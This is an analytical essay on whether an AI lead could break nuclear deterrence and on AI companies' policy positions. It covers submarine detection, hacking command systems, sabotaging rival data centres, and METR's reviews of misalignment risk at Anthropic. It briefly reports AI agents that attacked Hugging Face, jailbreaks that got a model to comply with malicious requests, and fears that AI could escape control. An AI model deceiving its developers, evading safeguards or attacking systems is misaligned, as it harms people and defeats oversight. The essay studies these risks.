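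Other writers start from the same premise but favor a different policy. Goldstein and Salib conclude that AI that could break nuclear deterrence would be a grave threat "regardless of who wins" the race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, treats the danger to nuclear deterrence as one of several reasons not to race at all.

### What would democracies do with their lead?

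The strongest claim about what AI might do is in a passage about autocracies. Amodei and Anthropic want democracies to take milder actions, as the table shows.

| Aim for democracies | Who and when | What it would take | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robust military superiority" | Amodei, October 2024 | Forces that would win a war | 2 |
| "Match and outclass them militarily" | Amodei, January 2026 | Better forces than the autocracies have | 2 |
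| Contain autocracies and limit their abuses of AI | Amodei, January 2026 | Superiority, and some way to put pressure on a nuclear power | 2, perhaps 3 |
| "Disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" | Amodei, January 2026 | Spies and hackers | Off the scale, as it concerns covert action |
| "Favorable terms with authoritarian states" | Anthropic, May 2026 | A strong bargaining position | 2 at most |
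| Mutual defence | Amodei, June 2026 | Enough drones and cyberdefences for the members | 1 |

Deterring an autocracy from aggression, or preventing it from dominating others militarily, would also take much less than disarming it. A country can do both by ensuring that an invader would lose more than it gained.

Two of the aims are vague enough to worry a rival. Amodei wants intelligence services to work against autocracies "from the inside" and does not exclude their nuclear forces as a target. That phrase could cover an influence operation against the officers who guard China's missiles, and influencing weapons operators is one of the methods he fears autocracies will use. Nothing in the essay suggests that he had this in mind, but a Chinese planner preparing for the worst would find nothing in it that rules this out.

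Limiting an autocracy's abuses of AI is difficult for a different reason, which is that those abuses help the government stay in power. Winter-Levy argues that nuclear weapons protect a government best on issues like this, where its survival is at stake. The US and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic output and still can't make it do things it strongly opposes. Military superiority at level 2 might therefore not be enough to change how China uses AI at home. Democracies would then have to offer China something it wanted, accept that they couldn't change its behavior, or acquire the ability to threaten its nuclear deterrent. Amodei's 2024 plan relied on the first option.

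### Two papers that discuss the balance directly

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) distinguish "subnuclear dominance" from a "strategic monopoly", which Amodei does not do. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then at Scale AI. Subnuclear dominance is the power to subdue adversaries whose nuclear deterrents still work. A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure might provide it, as might much better drones. A strategic monopoly would also upset the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the mercy of one state. On the five-step scale, subnuclear dominance is level 3 and a strategic monopoly is at least level 4.

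They name several routes to a monopoly. Sensors might make the ocean "transparent", AI might locate every mobile missile launcher, or a missile defence might stop whatever the victim fired back. They give each route about a sentence and don't estimate how likely it is.

They advise against trying for a monopoly. A secretive American project to build superintelligence would need a huge site that satellites could see and missiles could reach, and they expect that China would sabotage it before it succeeded. They want states to rely on the mutual threat of sabotage. Theirs is the clearest account of how AI could disarm a nuclear rival from anyone who now leads AI work at a large company, and they use it to argue against a bid for dominance.

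*Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, says Hendrycks and colleagues warn of opportunities for "a disarming preventive strike". The preventive attacks they discuss are by a state afraid of falling behind, against AI projects and data centres, though a reader could easily take the phrase to mean an attack on nuclear weapons. They do mention two proposals from the nuclear age that come close to level 5. By their account, the philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the US seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

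In *AI and International Security*, a paper published by OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask readers to suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times faster than before. By 2040 the field would have reached the level otherwise expected in 2130. The US plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry its nuclear missiles. Before the last of them went on its first patrol, sensing technology would already have reached the level once expected 50 years after that submarine's retirement.

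The paper assumes the tenfold figure and does not forecast it. Researchers are using AI to detect submarines' faint magnetic traces and to look for superconductors that could make sensors more sensitive, but in February 2026 Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough in such superconductors. A country would also have to turn any scientific advance into a network of working sensors across the oceans. If the country that owned the submarines also had good AI, it could use it to speed up research on making them quieter.

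The OpenAI paper is more even-handed about who would be in danger than Amodei's passage is. Pruet and colleagues note that three NATO countries and Russia all depend heavily on hidden submarines. They describe detecting these submarines as eroding stability, and they do not suggest that the US should seek to do it. They leave open whether AI could give anyone a decisive advantage.

People outside the companies make bolder claims. Goldstein and Salib report that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects superintelligent AI to find an adversary's nuclear weapons with sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues, using mostly American programmes as examples, that a country with a large lead could acquire the means for a disarming strike by the mid-2030s. Both are level 4 claims about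 what a leading power could do. Pimpale, a fellow at an American think tank, does not recommend such a strike, but thinks that the ability to carry one out would be enough to give a country enormous leverage.

### How reliable would a disarming strike have to be?

*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) argues that even a low probability of a single weapon surviving could be enough to deter a disarming strike. Suppose a country has 60 launchers, and an attacker has the same independent chance of disabling each one.

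| Chance of disabling each launcher | Chance of disabling all 60 | Average number left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 6 |
| 95% | 5% | 3 |
| 99% | 55% | 0.6 |
| 99.9% | 94% | 0.06 |
| 99.98% | 99% | 0.01 |

The table partly supports both sides of the argument. Going from 95% to 99% per launcher raises the chance of complete success from 5% to 55%, so better AI could matter a great deal to an attacker who was already very good. Yet at 99%, the attacker would have a 45% chance of facing at least one surviving launcher. If that launcher was a submarine, it could carry up to 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

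*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for when such an attack would be worth the risk. Let π be the chance of success, D the damage from retaliation and I the cost of the attack. The attacker breaks even when the value of success is (I + (1 − π)D) / π. If I is small compared with D, success must be worth about 19 times the damage at a 5% chance of success, about 0.8 times at 55% and about a hundredth at 99%. The formula assumes that waiting is safe and that every failure is equally bad. A government that expected to be attacked soon might accept much worse odds.

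Winter-Levy describes a long-running dispute over whether the attacker has to destroy every weapon. Most academics think that even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would be devastating. Supporters of "damage limitation", which has long been US policy, think losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On this view, AI that left an enemy with three launchers out of 60 would make American threats more believable, even though the enemy would not be disarmed. A lead could therefore change how a crisis ended without reaching level 4.

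### Finding the weapons

Of Amodei's three methods, finding submarines comes closest to disarming a rival, but it is very hard. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and seawater blocks radar. Modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide because neither crew has detected the other. AI might help by combining weak evidence from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellite searches for surface wakes. Even then, the attacker would have to track every submarine at once, be sure that each contact was a missile submarine, and have weapons close enough to strike them all.

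The defender can make this harder without matching the attacker's AI. A navy can play recordings of a submarine through an underwater loudspeaker, and an army can hide mobile launchers under netting or build dummies. If China built three convincing dummies for each of 60 real launchers, an attacker who couldn't tell them apart would have 240 targets instead of 60. Perry World House cites Edward Geist, a RAND researcher, for the view that AI may improve deception enough to keep deterrence intact. Geist calls this a "fog of war machine", a phrase Hendrycks and colleagues borrow for a possible superweapon that could undermine stability. The effect would depend on whether the side using it was hiding its own weapons or concealing an attack.

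Mobile launchers may be more exposed than submarines. The US probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at finding patterns in that kind of data. Winter-Levy notes that a breakthrough in this analysis could be invisible to other countries, since it would need no new satellites. China might then keep trusting launchers that the US could already find, though the US could not be sure it had found them all.

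### Influencing the crews

Amodei does not explain how an influence operation would stop a nuclear response. An attacker might try to persuade, bribe or frighten the people who carry out a launch order. Generous and colleagues cite a controversial study in which AI changed strongly held opinions about 15% of the time, a high rate for persuasion but far too low to disarm a rival. Even a method that worked on 90% of crews would leave six of 60 launchers able to fire. Submarine crews are also hard to reach on patrol, because they limit their communications to avoid detection.

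Deceiving the few people who give the order would be more effective. In the US, as far as the public knows, the president alone has the authority to order a nuclear launch. Goldstein and Salib call this a potential single point of failure and suggest that the US could share the authority more widely if sole authority seemed too dangerous. Sharing it would make an attack on the leadership less useful but an unauthorised launch more likely.

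### One command system, many launchers

The 60 launchers are not really independent because they share a command system, and a launcher that never receives an order may be as harmless as a destroyed one. Suppose a cyberattack has a 60% chance of blocking the order to every launcher for as long as the attacker needs. The attacker then has a 60% chance of stopping all 60, compared with 5% if it hits them one by one with 95% reliability against each. This is the strongest argument that AI could defeat a deterrent without near-perfect weapons, and cyberattacks rely on the kind of skill in which AI has improved fastest.

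A failed cyberattack on the shared system would also leave all 60 launchers able to fire, whereas hitting them one by one leaves three on average. An attacker could combine the two methods, but the victim might detect the cyberattack first, which would give it a reason to launch.

Nuclear states have tried hard to avoid depending on one system. The American command network has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort", in which the prime minister may tell the commander what to do if the government no longer exists. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand, a system to ensure retaliation after its leaders were dead. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) describes automated systems of this kind as a hedge against a strike that cripples the command network, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI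 Race* (2026) suggests they might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground.

Under these arrangements, a cyberattack that cut off headquarters would not be enough to disarm a rival if officers elsewhere have instructions for what to do when they lose contact. The weapons are not on a network, so an attacker can't hack them directly. Even if Amodei is right that the strongest AI could compromise any computer system, some of the instructions are on paper and can't be hacked.

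### Why blinding satellites does not disarm anyone

Satellites that detect the heat of missile launches give a government perhaps half an hour's warning of an attack by land-based missiles, enough time to fire its own missiles before the attacker's arrive. An attacker who hacked the satellites could take away some or all of that time.

Losing satellite warning would matter most for missiles in underground silos. Their positions are known, so they may have to launch before the attacker's warheads land. Submarines and hidden mobile launchers can wait because they are hard to find. Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines, could still retaliate without any satellite warning. Ground radars would still detect incoming missiles, though later, and a sudden failure of the satellites could itself alert the victim.

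Pimpale makes it clear that hacking the satellites achieves little alone. It only helps prevent a launch on warning. The attacker must also destroy the submarines, mobile launchers and silos, intercept any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Hacking the satellites is the least convincing of Amodei's examples if he means it as a way to disarm a country, though it could be a useful part of a larger attack.

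### Could AI make the whole attack affordable?

Pimpale argues that the six tasks are expensive but possible. A country with enough money could use large numbers of radar satellites to look for submarine wakes, follow the submarines with underwater drones, and put tens of thousands of missile interceptors into orbit. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, because so much of that money goes to engineers and paperwork. The lagging country would still pay the old prices for its new missiles, so it would run out of money first.

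The figures do not quite support this. In Pimpale's example, an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million, so the defender has to spend ten times as much as the attacker. Pimpale then supposes a hundredfold cut in the interceptor's price, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would bring the price to $1 million, the same as the missile, and the follower could still keep up by spending as much as the leader.

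Even a tenfold cut may be optimistic. Pimpale cites two rocket companies that spend 28% to 48% of their money on research and development and another 21% to 22% on administration. The remaining 31% to 51% goes to building and launching rockets. If AI eliminated the research, development and administration costs but left the rest unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. A tenfold cut would also require large savings in production. AI could make production and parts cheaper, and Pimpale thinks military contractors have more waste to cut.

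Such a programme would also be hard to hide. A rival could watch thousands of satellites and interceptors go into orbit over several years, and build more missiles and decoys in response. The programme would take much longer than the 12 to 24 months by which Anthropic hopes the US will lead, so that lead would be enough only if it lasted well beyond that period or kept growing.

Very rapid progress in AI could overturn these doubts. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who gave the 80,000 Hours interview with Winter-Levy, thinks governments should take seriously the possibility that AI goes from below human ability to far above it within months. A rival would then have little time to build decoys or change its command system. But the leading country's armed forces would also have little time to prepare, and they would have to carry out thousands of steps correctly in an attack they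 had never been able to rehearse. Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. To act on the report, the president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and would not know whether it had until after the missiles were launched.

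## Would pursuing a decisive lead make democracies safer?

AI company leaders present a lead as protection against both an authoritarian state with better AI than democracies and AI that its own developers cannot control. It is less obvious how a lead would help with the second danger, since hurrying to stay ahead leaves less time for safety. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei acknowledged a "genuine tension" between staying ahead and taking time for safety, but he thinks a long enough lead would ease it.

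### How a lead is supposed to buy time

Amodei believes nobody can stop the technology. He argues that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company refused to build it, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian states would continue, because the rewards are enormous and nobody could enforce an agreement to stop. Democracies can still slow those states down by denying them chips, and use the delay to build AI more carefully. He thinks the delay could last a few years at most, because China will eventually make its own chips.

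Anthropic argues that a close race would discourage caution, because American and Chinese companies would feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments would hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. Anthropic also says that Chinese developers already take less care. Only 3 of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a reason to prefer an American lead, but they mostly concern misuse by people, and a lead would not protect against a DeepSeek model that anyone can already download.

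The argument depends on three conditions. The lead has to be real, and longer than the safety work takes. The leader has to use that time for safety work. And the rival must neither steal the leader's models nor attack before falling too far behind.

Even if all three hold, a lead only postpones the danger from the follower's AI. Suppose American companies spend two years making powerful AI safe, and China then builds equally powerful AI with less care. The two years help if Chinese developers have adopted the American safety methods by then, or if American AI can contain a Chinese system that goes wrong. In his November essay, Amodei hopes that companies will publish their safety methods and competitors will copy them, but a country guarding its lead has a reason to publish less.

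### Would the leader spend the time on safety?

American companies compete with each other as well as with China. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI took only weeks to match Anthropic on a British hacking test. If Anthropic had delayed its next model by three months for extra safety work, the US would still have been ahead of China, but Anthropic might have lost customers to OpenAI. So a national lead gives no single company much room to slow down. In a January essay, Amodei proposed a common legal framework for companies in democracies to address this, but he also complained that American policymakers had largely rejected even modest proposals.

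In the summer of 2026, the US had a lead and its companies sped up. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The agents he had in mind would be as badly behaved as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable. He added that less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

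He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, and studying them would have taught researchers little about stronger ones. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk of disaster. His plan for gaining that time starts with placing outside evaluators inside each company, a step Anthropic committed to on its own, because a promise to go slowly means little if nobody can check it. Some agreements between competitors about pace would be legally difficult without government support.

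Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Amodei also wants legislation, but until Congress passes it, the companies that stand to gain most from moving fast will decide how much of the lead to give up by slowing down.

Secrecy makes that decision hard for outsiders to judge. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, got unusually good access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that it was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster. Removing it is a sensible way to protect a lead, but voters and allied governments then have to take METR's word for how the leader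 is behaving.

The record of 2026 supports a narrower version of the safety argument. A lead can allow time for caution, but laws and inspectors are needed to ensure it, and the US did not need a longer lead to start on either.

### Can anyone control what the race would build?

Max Tegmark thinks the race would be disastrous whoever won it. His essay *The Hopium Wars* calls the entente strategy a delusion and distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", which both sides lose if either one finishes. He considers the race to build AI that matches or exceeds humans a suicide race because he believes developers are closer to building such AI than to controlling it. He also expects that a coalition that scales quickly will push China to do the same, and that both will then cut corners.

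He argues that companies have mostly trained models not to say harmful things, which does not show that the models have no harmful goals. He challenges anyone who disagrees to publish a plan for controlling such AI. He does not believe companies that claim to have a secret plan, because even a company that lost the race would be better off if the winner's AI were under control, and so would have a strong reason to share its plan.

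Amodei accepts that models are unpredictable and that some dangers may appear only after testing. He denies that theory alone shows that loss of control is inevitable or even probable, and thinks pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He hopes to manage the risk by combining several methods, including training a model on a written set of principles and examining its internal workings to check whether the training worked. He has written that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

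The best recent evidence does not fully support either of them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, widespread and hidden misalignment, meaning aims that their developers did not intend. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026. It attributed this mainly to the models not being capable enough to cause one, and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

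The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it removed nothing. Their finding still matters a great deal to the case for a lead. If the models are safe mainly because of what they cannot yet do, each more capable model weakens that reassurance, and a race produces such models sooner. Anthropic had also become less confident. A blog post about its report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The company had also discovered an eleven-month gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse.

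Control may still be possible, and the disagreement is largely about how long it would take to achieve. Amodei thinks one or two extra years could make a great difference, and export controls might provide them. Tegmark writes that it would be worth waiting "another couple of decades". If control takes that long, no lead based on chips will last long enough, and the coalition would be the first to lose control of its AI. Tegmark's objection is therefore the only one that could completely defeat the safety argument. METR's review makes it more plausible, but nobody yet knows how long the work will take.

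A commenter on Tegmark's essay suggested that people also disagree about whether losing control of AI is a greater danger than permanent authoritarian rule. The commenter put Amodei's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% to 25%, and guessed that he saw a 50% to 75% chance of lasting authoritarianism if nobody acted to prevent it. These figures are one reader's impressions, but they show how people who agree about the technology could disagree about whether to race.

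Suppose racing raises the chance of losing control of AI from 10% to 20%. Someone who thinks it also lowers the chance of permanent authoritarian rule from 50% to 30% should favour racing unless losing control is at least twice as bad as permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who puts the chance of permanent authoritarian rule at only 5% should oppose racing unless such rule is more than twice as bad as losing control, because racing could lower that chance by at most five percentage points while raising the chance of losing control by ten.

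Tegmark proposes concentrating instead on "tool AI", which people can control and use for particular goals such as finding medicines or preventing road deaths. Each country would set safety standards for AI as it already does for drugs and aircraft. Anyone who wanted to build AI that might escape control would first need a numerical guarantee of safety, like the requirement that jet engines fail at a rate below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the US and China to adopt such rules separately, for their own protection, and then to press other countries to follow.

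This partly answers Amodei's claim that autocracies would never stop. A government that believed an AI would overthrow it could decide not to build it, even without a treaty. But a single government that trusted its engineers, or feared the US more than the AI, could keep going. It has also become harder since 2024 to say what counts as tool AI, because companies now sell general-purpose agents that can do medical research and break into computer networks.

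### Would a rival wait?

If China's leaders believe what Amodei has written about the power of a lead, they expect to become militarily helpless and know their position is getting worse every month. That gives them a reason to steal the leading models, or to damage the data centres that train them, while they still can. If they don't believe him, they have less reason to attack but also less reason to accept the coalition's bargain. So a threat convincing enough to make China accept the bargain may instead provoke theft or sabotage.

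Amodei writes in a footnote that countries might disagree about whether nuclear deterrence still works against powerful AI, and that the disagreement could itself be destabilising. China might fear that its deterrent was about to fail even if the US could not defeat it.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang built a proposal around this fear in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each power watches the other's largest AI projects. If one of them seems to be making a bid for dominance, the other disrupts it, starting with the least violent methods:

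- spying on the project;
- secretly corrupting a training run or damaging the chips;
- openly hacking the data centre's power or cooling systems;
- bombing the data centre, as a last resort.

Because each power knows the other can do this, neither has much to gain from trying for a decisive lead. Under the proposal, governments would state in advance how they would respond to specific actions, build data centres far from cities, and eventually allow inspections. If it worked, no country could get a decisive lead, and the entente strategy would fail at its first step.

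A rival would find it hard to know when to act because a bid for AI dominance, unlike a missile launch, looks much like ordinary business until late in the process. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how uncertain even a well-informed observer can be. With extensive access to Anthropic's private data, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but still thought those models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold for AI that automates research. Much of the evidence could plausibly be read in more than one way. A Chinese intelligence officer would have to make a similar judgement with far less information, and might sabotage a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

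Sabotage might also achieve little. If an attacker destroyed one data centre, copies of the model would survive elsewhere, and the company could continue at another site. Bombing a data centre on American soil would risk war between nuclear powers. Israel destroyed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 without starting a war, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The Soviet Union's response to the American atomic monopoly may be a better guide. Rather than attack the US, it used spies to steal the design of the plutonium bomb and built its own.

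Theft and covert sabotage are therefore more likely than an open attack, and a coalition could prepare for them. In June, Amodei proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to protect their model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and to test their defences regularly. After a theft, the leader would lose the time for safety work that the lead was supposed to provide.

The risk of provoking China is a much stronger objection to seeking a decisive advantage than to seeking a modest lead. China has little reason to risk a war over a 12-month gap that it expects to close. It has more reason to do so if it believes the gap will keep growing, and Anthropic's preferred scenario for 2028 describes an "overwhelming AI advantage" that is still increasing. A longer lead would give the coalition more time to work on safety, but it would also make China feel more threatened.

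### Agreements with adversaries

Amodei often compares AI with nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, an essay from the Toda Peace Institute in Tokyo, Ryan (2026) argues that Amodei has overlooked how governments dealt with those weapons. They created a non-proliferation treaty and a system of inspections designed for rivals as well as friends. A closed coalition cannot inspect the places outside its borders where dangers may arise, and it asks other countries to obey rules they had no part in writing. An engineered disease would harm the coalition's members too, and poor countries with weak health systems would be among the worst affected.

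Ryan raises the main difficulty with this view, which is that inspections may not work. Governments spent a decade negotiating a way to check compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the US rejected the draft. Ryan concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early, through the United Nations. AI may be easier to inspect than biology in one respect, because training a frontier model takes so many chips that a satellite can see the building that houses them. But inspectors would also have to find out what the chips were computing, and a company or government would have strong reasons to hide that.

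Amodei's position has moved closer to Ryan's since January, when he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI. He made an exception for biological weapons, arguing that even dictatorships do not want terrorists to release a plague. His September plan included coordination with authoritarian governments, and in November he praised the White House for setting up a hotline with China to report AI incidents.

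He and Anthropic can also reply that a lead makes agreement more likely. Anthropic thinks talks with China about safety will go best when the US has a large advantage, because China will then have more reason to listen. The nuclear record is mixed. In 1946, when only the US had atomic bombs, it proposed putting atomic energy under international control, but the Soviet Union refused. The two countries first limited their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But they had already banned nuclear tests above ground in 1963, when the US had several times as many warheads.

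Ryan's objection counts against waiting for a decisive advantage before starting talks, because some of the worst dangers could come from a laboratory outside the coalition during the wait. It doesn't rule out pursuing a lead, since a country can hold one and negotiate at the same time.

### Which governments should have the lead?

Current Affairs' *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* rejects the division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It argues that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people, while the danger a country poses to others depends on whether it is aggressive. By that standard, it considers the US much more dangerous than China, citing Vietnam, the wars after the September 11 attacks, and the recent seizure of Venezuela's president. It also accuses Amodei of ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country arms to defend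 itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms in turn, and both become less safe. It links the word "entente" to 1914, when two armed alliances turned a local crisis into a world war.

The distinction between repression and aggression is a good one. Political scientists have found that democracies rarely fight each other but do fight non-democracies, so the leading country's elections give China no particular reason to feel safe. But Current Affairs never mentions Taiwan, which China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. It also gives little weight to Amodei's other reason for opposing a Chinese lead, which China's record abroad does not address. He worries that AI could make repression permanent for people who cannot vote against it.

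Chinese experts have made a related criticism. Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), by Yao Xu and Guo Borui, observes that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the US. They argue that the limit would apply everywhere if his aim were the safety of humanity. Amodei has suggested that some offensive uses of such weapons should count as crimes against humanity, but he defends their use against foreign enemies. The Fudan paper also objects that his coalition ties technical standards to ideology.

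Other democracies can share in a lead held by American companies only as long as the American government agrees. Fudan University gives an example that should worry America's allies as well. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its best models for foreigners, including those living in the US. Anthropic could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

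Amodei draws "bright red lines" against democratic governments using AI for domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and he does not think existing law is enough to prevent either. For example, the US Constitution probably would not stop the government from recording every conversation in public places. Until recently nobody could have listened to all the recordings, but AI could transcribe them and work out the political loyalties of most citizens. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, with great caution. His main fear is that a handful of people could command a drone army without needing anyone else to cooperate, whereas human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order.

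It is much less clear who would enforce these limits. Amodei suggests that judges or a legal review panel could have an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. But courts usually act after someone complains, and they may never hear of a secret programme. A drone operation could also be over within hours. The switch would work only if the armed forces installed it and left it connected. Amodei also suggests training the weapons to recognise and obey legitimate authority. That would require reliable control over AI, which METR found Anthropic had not yet demonstrated.

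A company could refuse to supply a government that crossed the lines, but Anthropic's attempt to get assurances from the Pentagon that it wouldn't cross them ended in court, and Amodei himself thinks AI companies need close watching. Allied governments would have little leverage over the country that supplies their AI. That leaves Congress, which could write the limits into law and pay for inspectors with access to classified programmes. Until it does, a decisive American lead might protect democracies from China but leave them little protection against an American government that misused that lead.

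## What have the companies asked of the US government?

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what a national AI plan should include. President Trump had already made it official policy for America to dominate AI. The White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy received 8,755 comments, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sent one. All three claimed less about war than Amodei had in his essays, and most of what they asked for would make sense even if AI never decided a war. The main exception is keeping advanced chips out of China, which Anthropic has repeatedly requested since.

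### Anthropic's filing of March 2025

Anthropic (2025) told officials that powerful AI could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On its website, Anthropic summarised the filing more firmly, writing that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In the filing, it also predicted more loosely that someone would build such AI before Trump's term ends in January 2029. In June 2026, Amodei estimated that it would take another year or two if trends held, which makes the website's version look early, though the forecasts in the filing could still be right.

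Anthropic made requests in six areas:

- Testing: the government should keep its AI Safety Institute and learn to test any powerful model, American or foreign, for dangerous abilities. DeepSeek's R1 had answered most of Anthropic's questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's malicious intent was clear.
- Export controls: the government should restrict more chips and some model weights, and spend more on enforcement.
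- Laboratory security: AI companies and intelligence agencies should share classified information about threats, and company staff should get security clearances faster. A single stolen model could undermine the chip controls.
- Power: the US should build 50 gigawatts of generating capacity for AI by 2027, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors. Anthropic expected a single frontier training run to need five.
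- Government use: agencies should find every task in which federal employees process text, images, audio or video, and add AI to it.
- Economic data: official surveys should ask how people and businesses use AI, so that the government notices early if jobs start to disappear.

The requests about chips were the most detailed. Anthropic, for example, asked the government to control exports of the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to stay within American limits. The H20 is worse than the H100 at the first stage of training, but it has a lot of fast memory. This helps it generate text faster, because a chip has to keep fetching the model's weights from memory as it generates. Reasoning models learn by generating huge numbers of trial answers, so the H20 was valuable for training as well as for running finished models.

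Anthropic also asked the government to tighten the "diffusion rule", which the Biden administration had issued that January to sort countries into three tiers for chip exports. Buyers in the middle tier could order up to 1,700 H100s, worth about $40 million, without review. Thirty companies each ordering slightly fewer could together have imported about 51,000. Anthropic wanted a lower limit, and it wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US before hosting more than 50,000 chips.

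### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's filing has much more about China. Lehane (2025), the company's vice-president for global affairs, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the US by 2030 and that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". Some of the Chinese advantages he listed were complaints about rules in democracies. He wrote that American states had introduced 781 AI bills that year, which would be easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones, and that Chinese developers could train on copyrighted works without worrying about the owners' rights.

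Lehane wanted the federal government to shield companies from state laws on frontier models if they volunteered to work with it on security. He also wanted it to defend American companies' right to train on copyrighted material. He called this a matter of national security and wrote that the race would be "effectively over" without that right.

That last claim is hard to accept. According to Anthropic, leading Chinese laboratories say chips are a chief constraint on their progress, so free access to data has not been enough for them to catch up. Even if the US did need its companies to train on every book, it would not follow that the books should be free. American law already lets musicians record a published song without the songwriter's permission if they pay a set fee, and Congress could do the same for training data.

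In March 2025, OpenAI's position on chip exports was close to Anthropic's. Lehane proposed keeping the three tiers of countries, moving more countries into the top tier, and leaving China in the bottom one. He also suggested extending controls to chips used to run models on a large scale, which would include the H20. Five months later, Altman said he doubted that export controls work.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) mentions China only in a passage about patents. Google asked for "balanced" export controls and complained that the diffusion rule put a disproportionate burden on American cloud companies such as itself. Like OpenAI, it wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models and wanted to keep training on copyrighted work. It preferred voluntary tests and hoped other countries would accept the results of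 tests a company had done with its home government.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | A rival the US should remain "dominant over" | The main argument for most requests | Only in connection with patents |
| Chip exports | Tighter, including the H20 | Closed to China, easier for most other countries | Lighter rules for cloud companies |
| Security | Classified links with intelligence agencies | Classified warnings for companies that volunteer | More sharing of information about threats |
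| State laws | No request | Federal override for volunteers | Federal override for frontier models |
| Copyright | No request | Protect training as fair use | Keep existing exceptions |
| Strength of claim | 1, close to 2 | 1 | 1 |

Anthropic gets the highest grade because it wrote that AI could give the US "strategic advantages" over its adversaries. But it described dominance in AI and did not claim that a lead would win a war. OpenAI used the most combative language, but mostly about whose AI the world would use. In its most military proposal, OpenAI asked the government to pay for models trained on secret data, for work such as analysing satellite images and "classified nuclear tasks".

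The filings from Anthropic and OpenAI therefore claim less than their leaders' essays. Altman had predicted new cyberweapons in July 2024. Amodei had made "robust military superiority" an aim of the entente strategy five months before Anthropic's filing, which leaves out both this aim and the coalition of democracies. A footnote does refer officials to *Machines of Loving Grace*, which contains both. Google's filing is about as mild as the blog post by Hassabis and Manyika. The companies may have seen no need to argue for superiority when the administration had already said it wanted dominance. But this meant that Anthropic asked for chip controls without giving officials its strongest reason for them.

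### What Washington did in 2025

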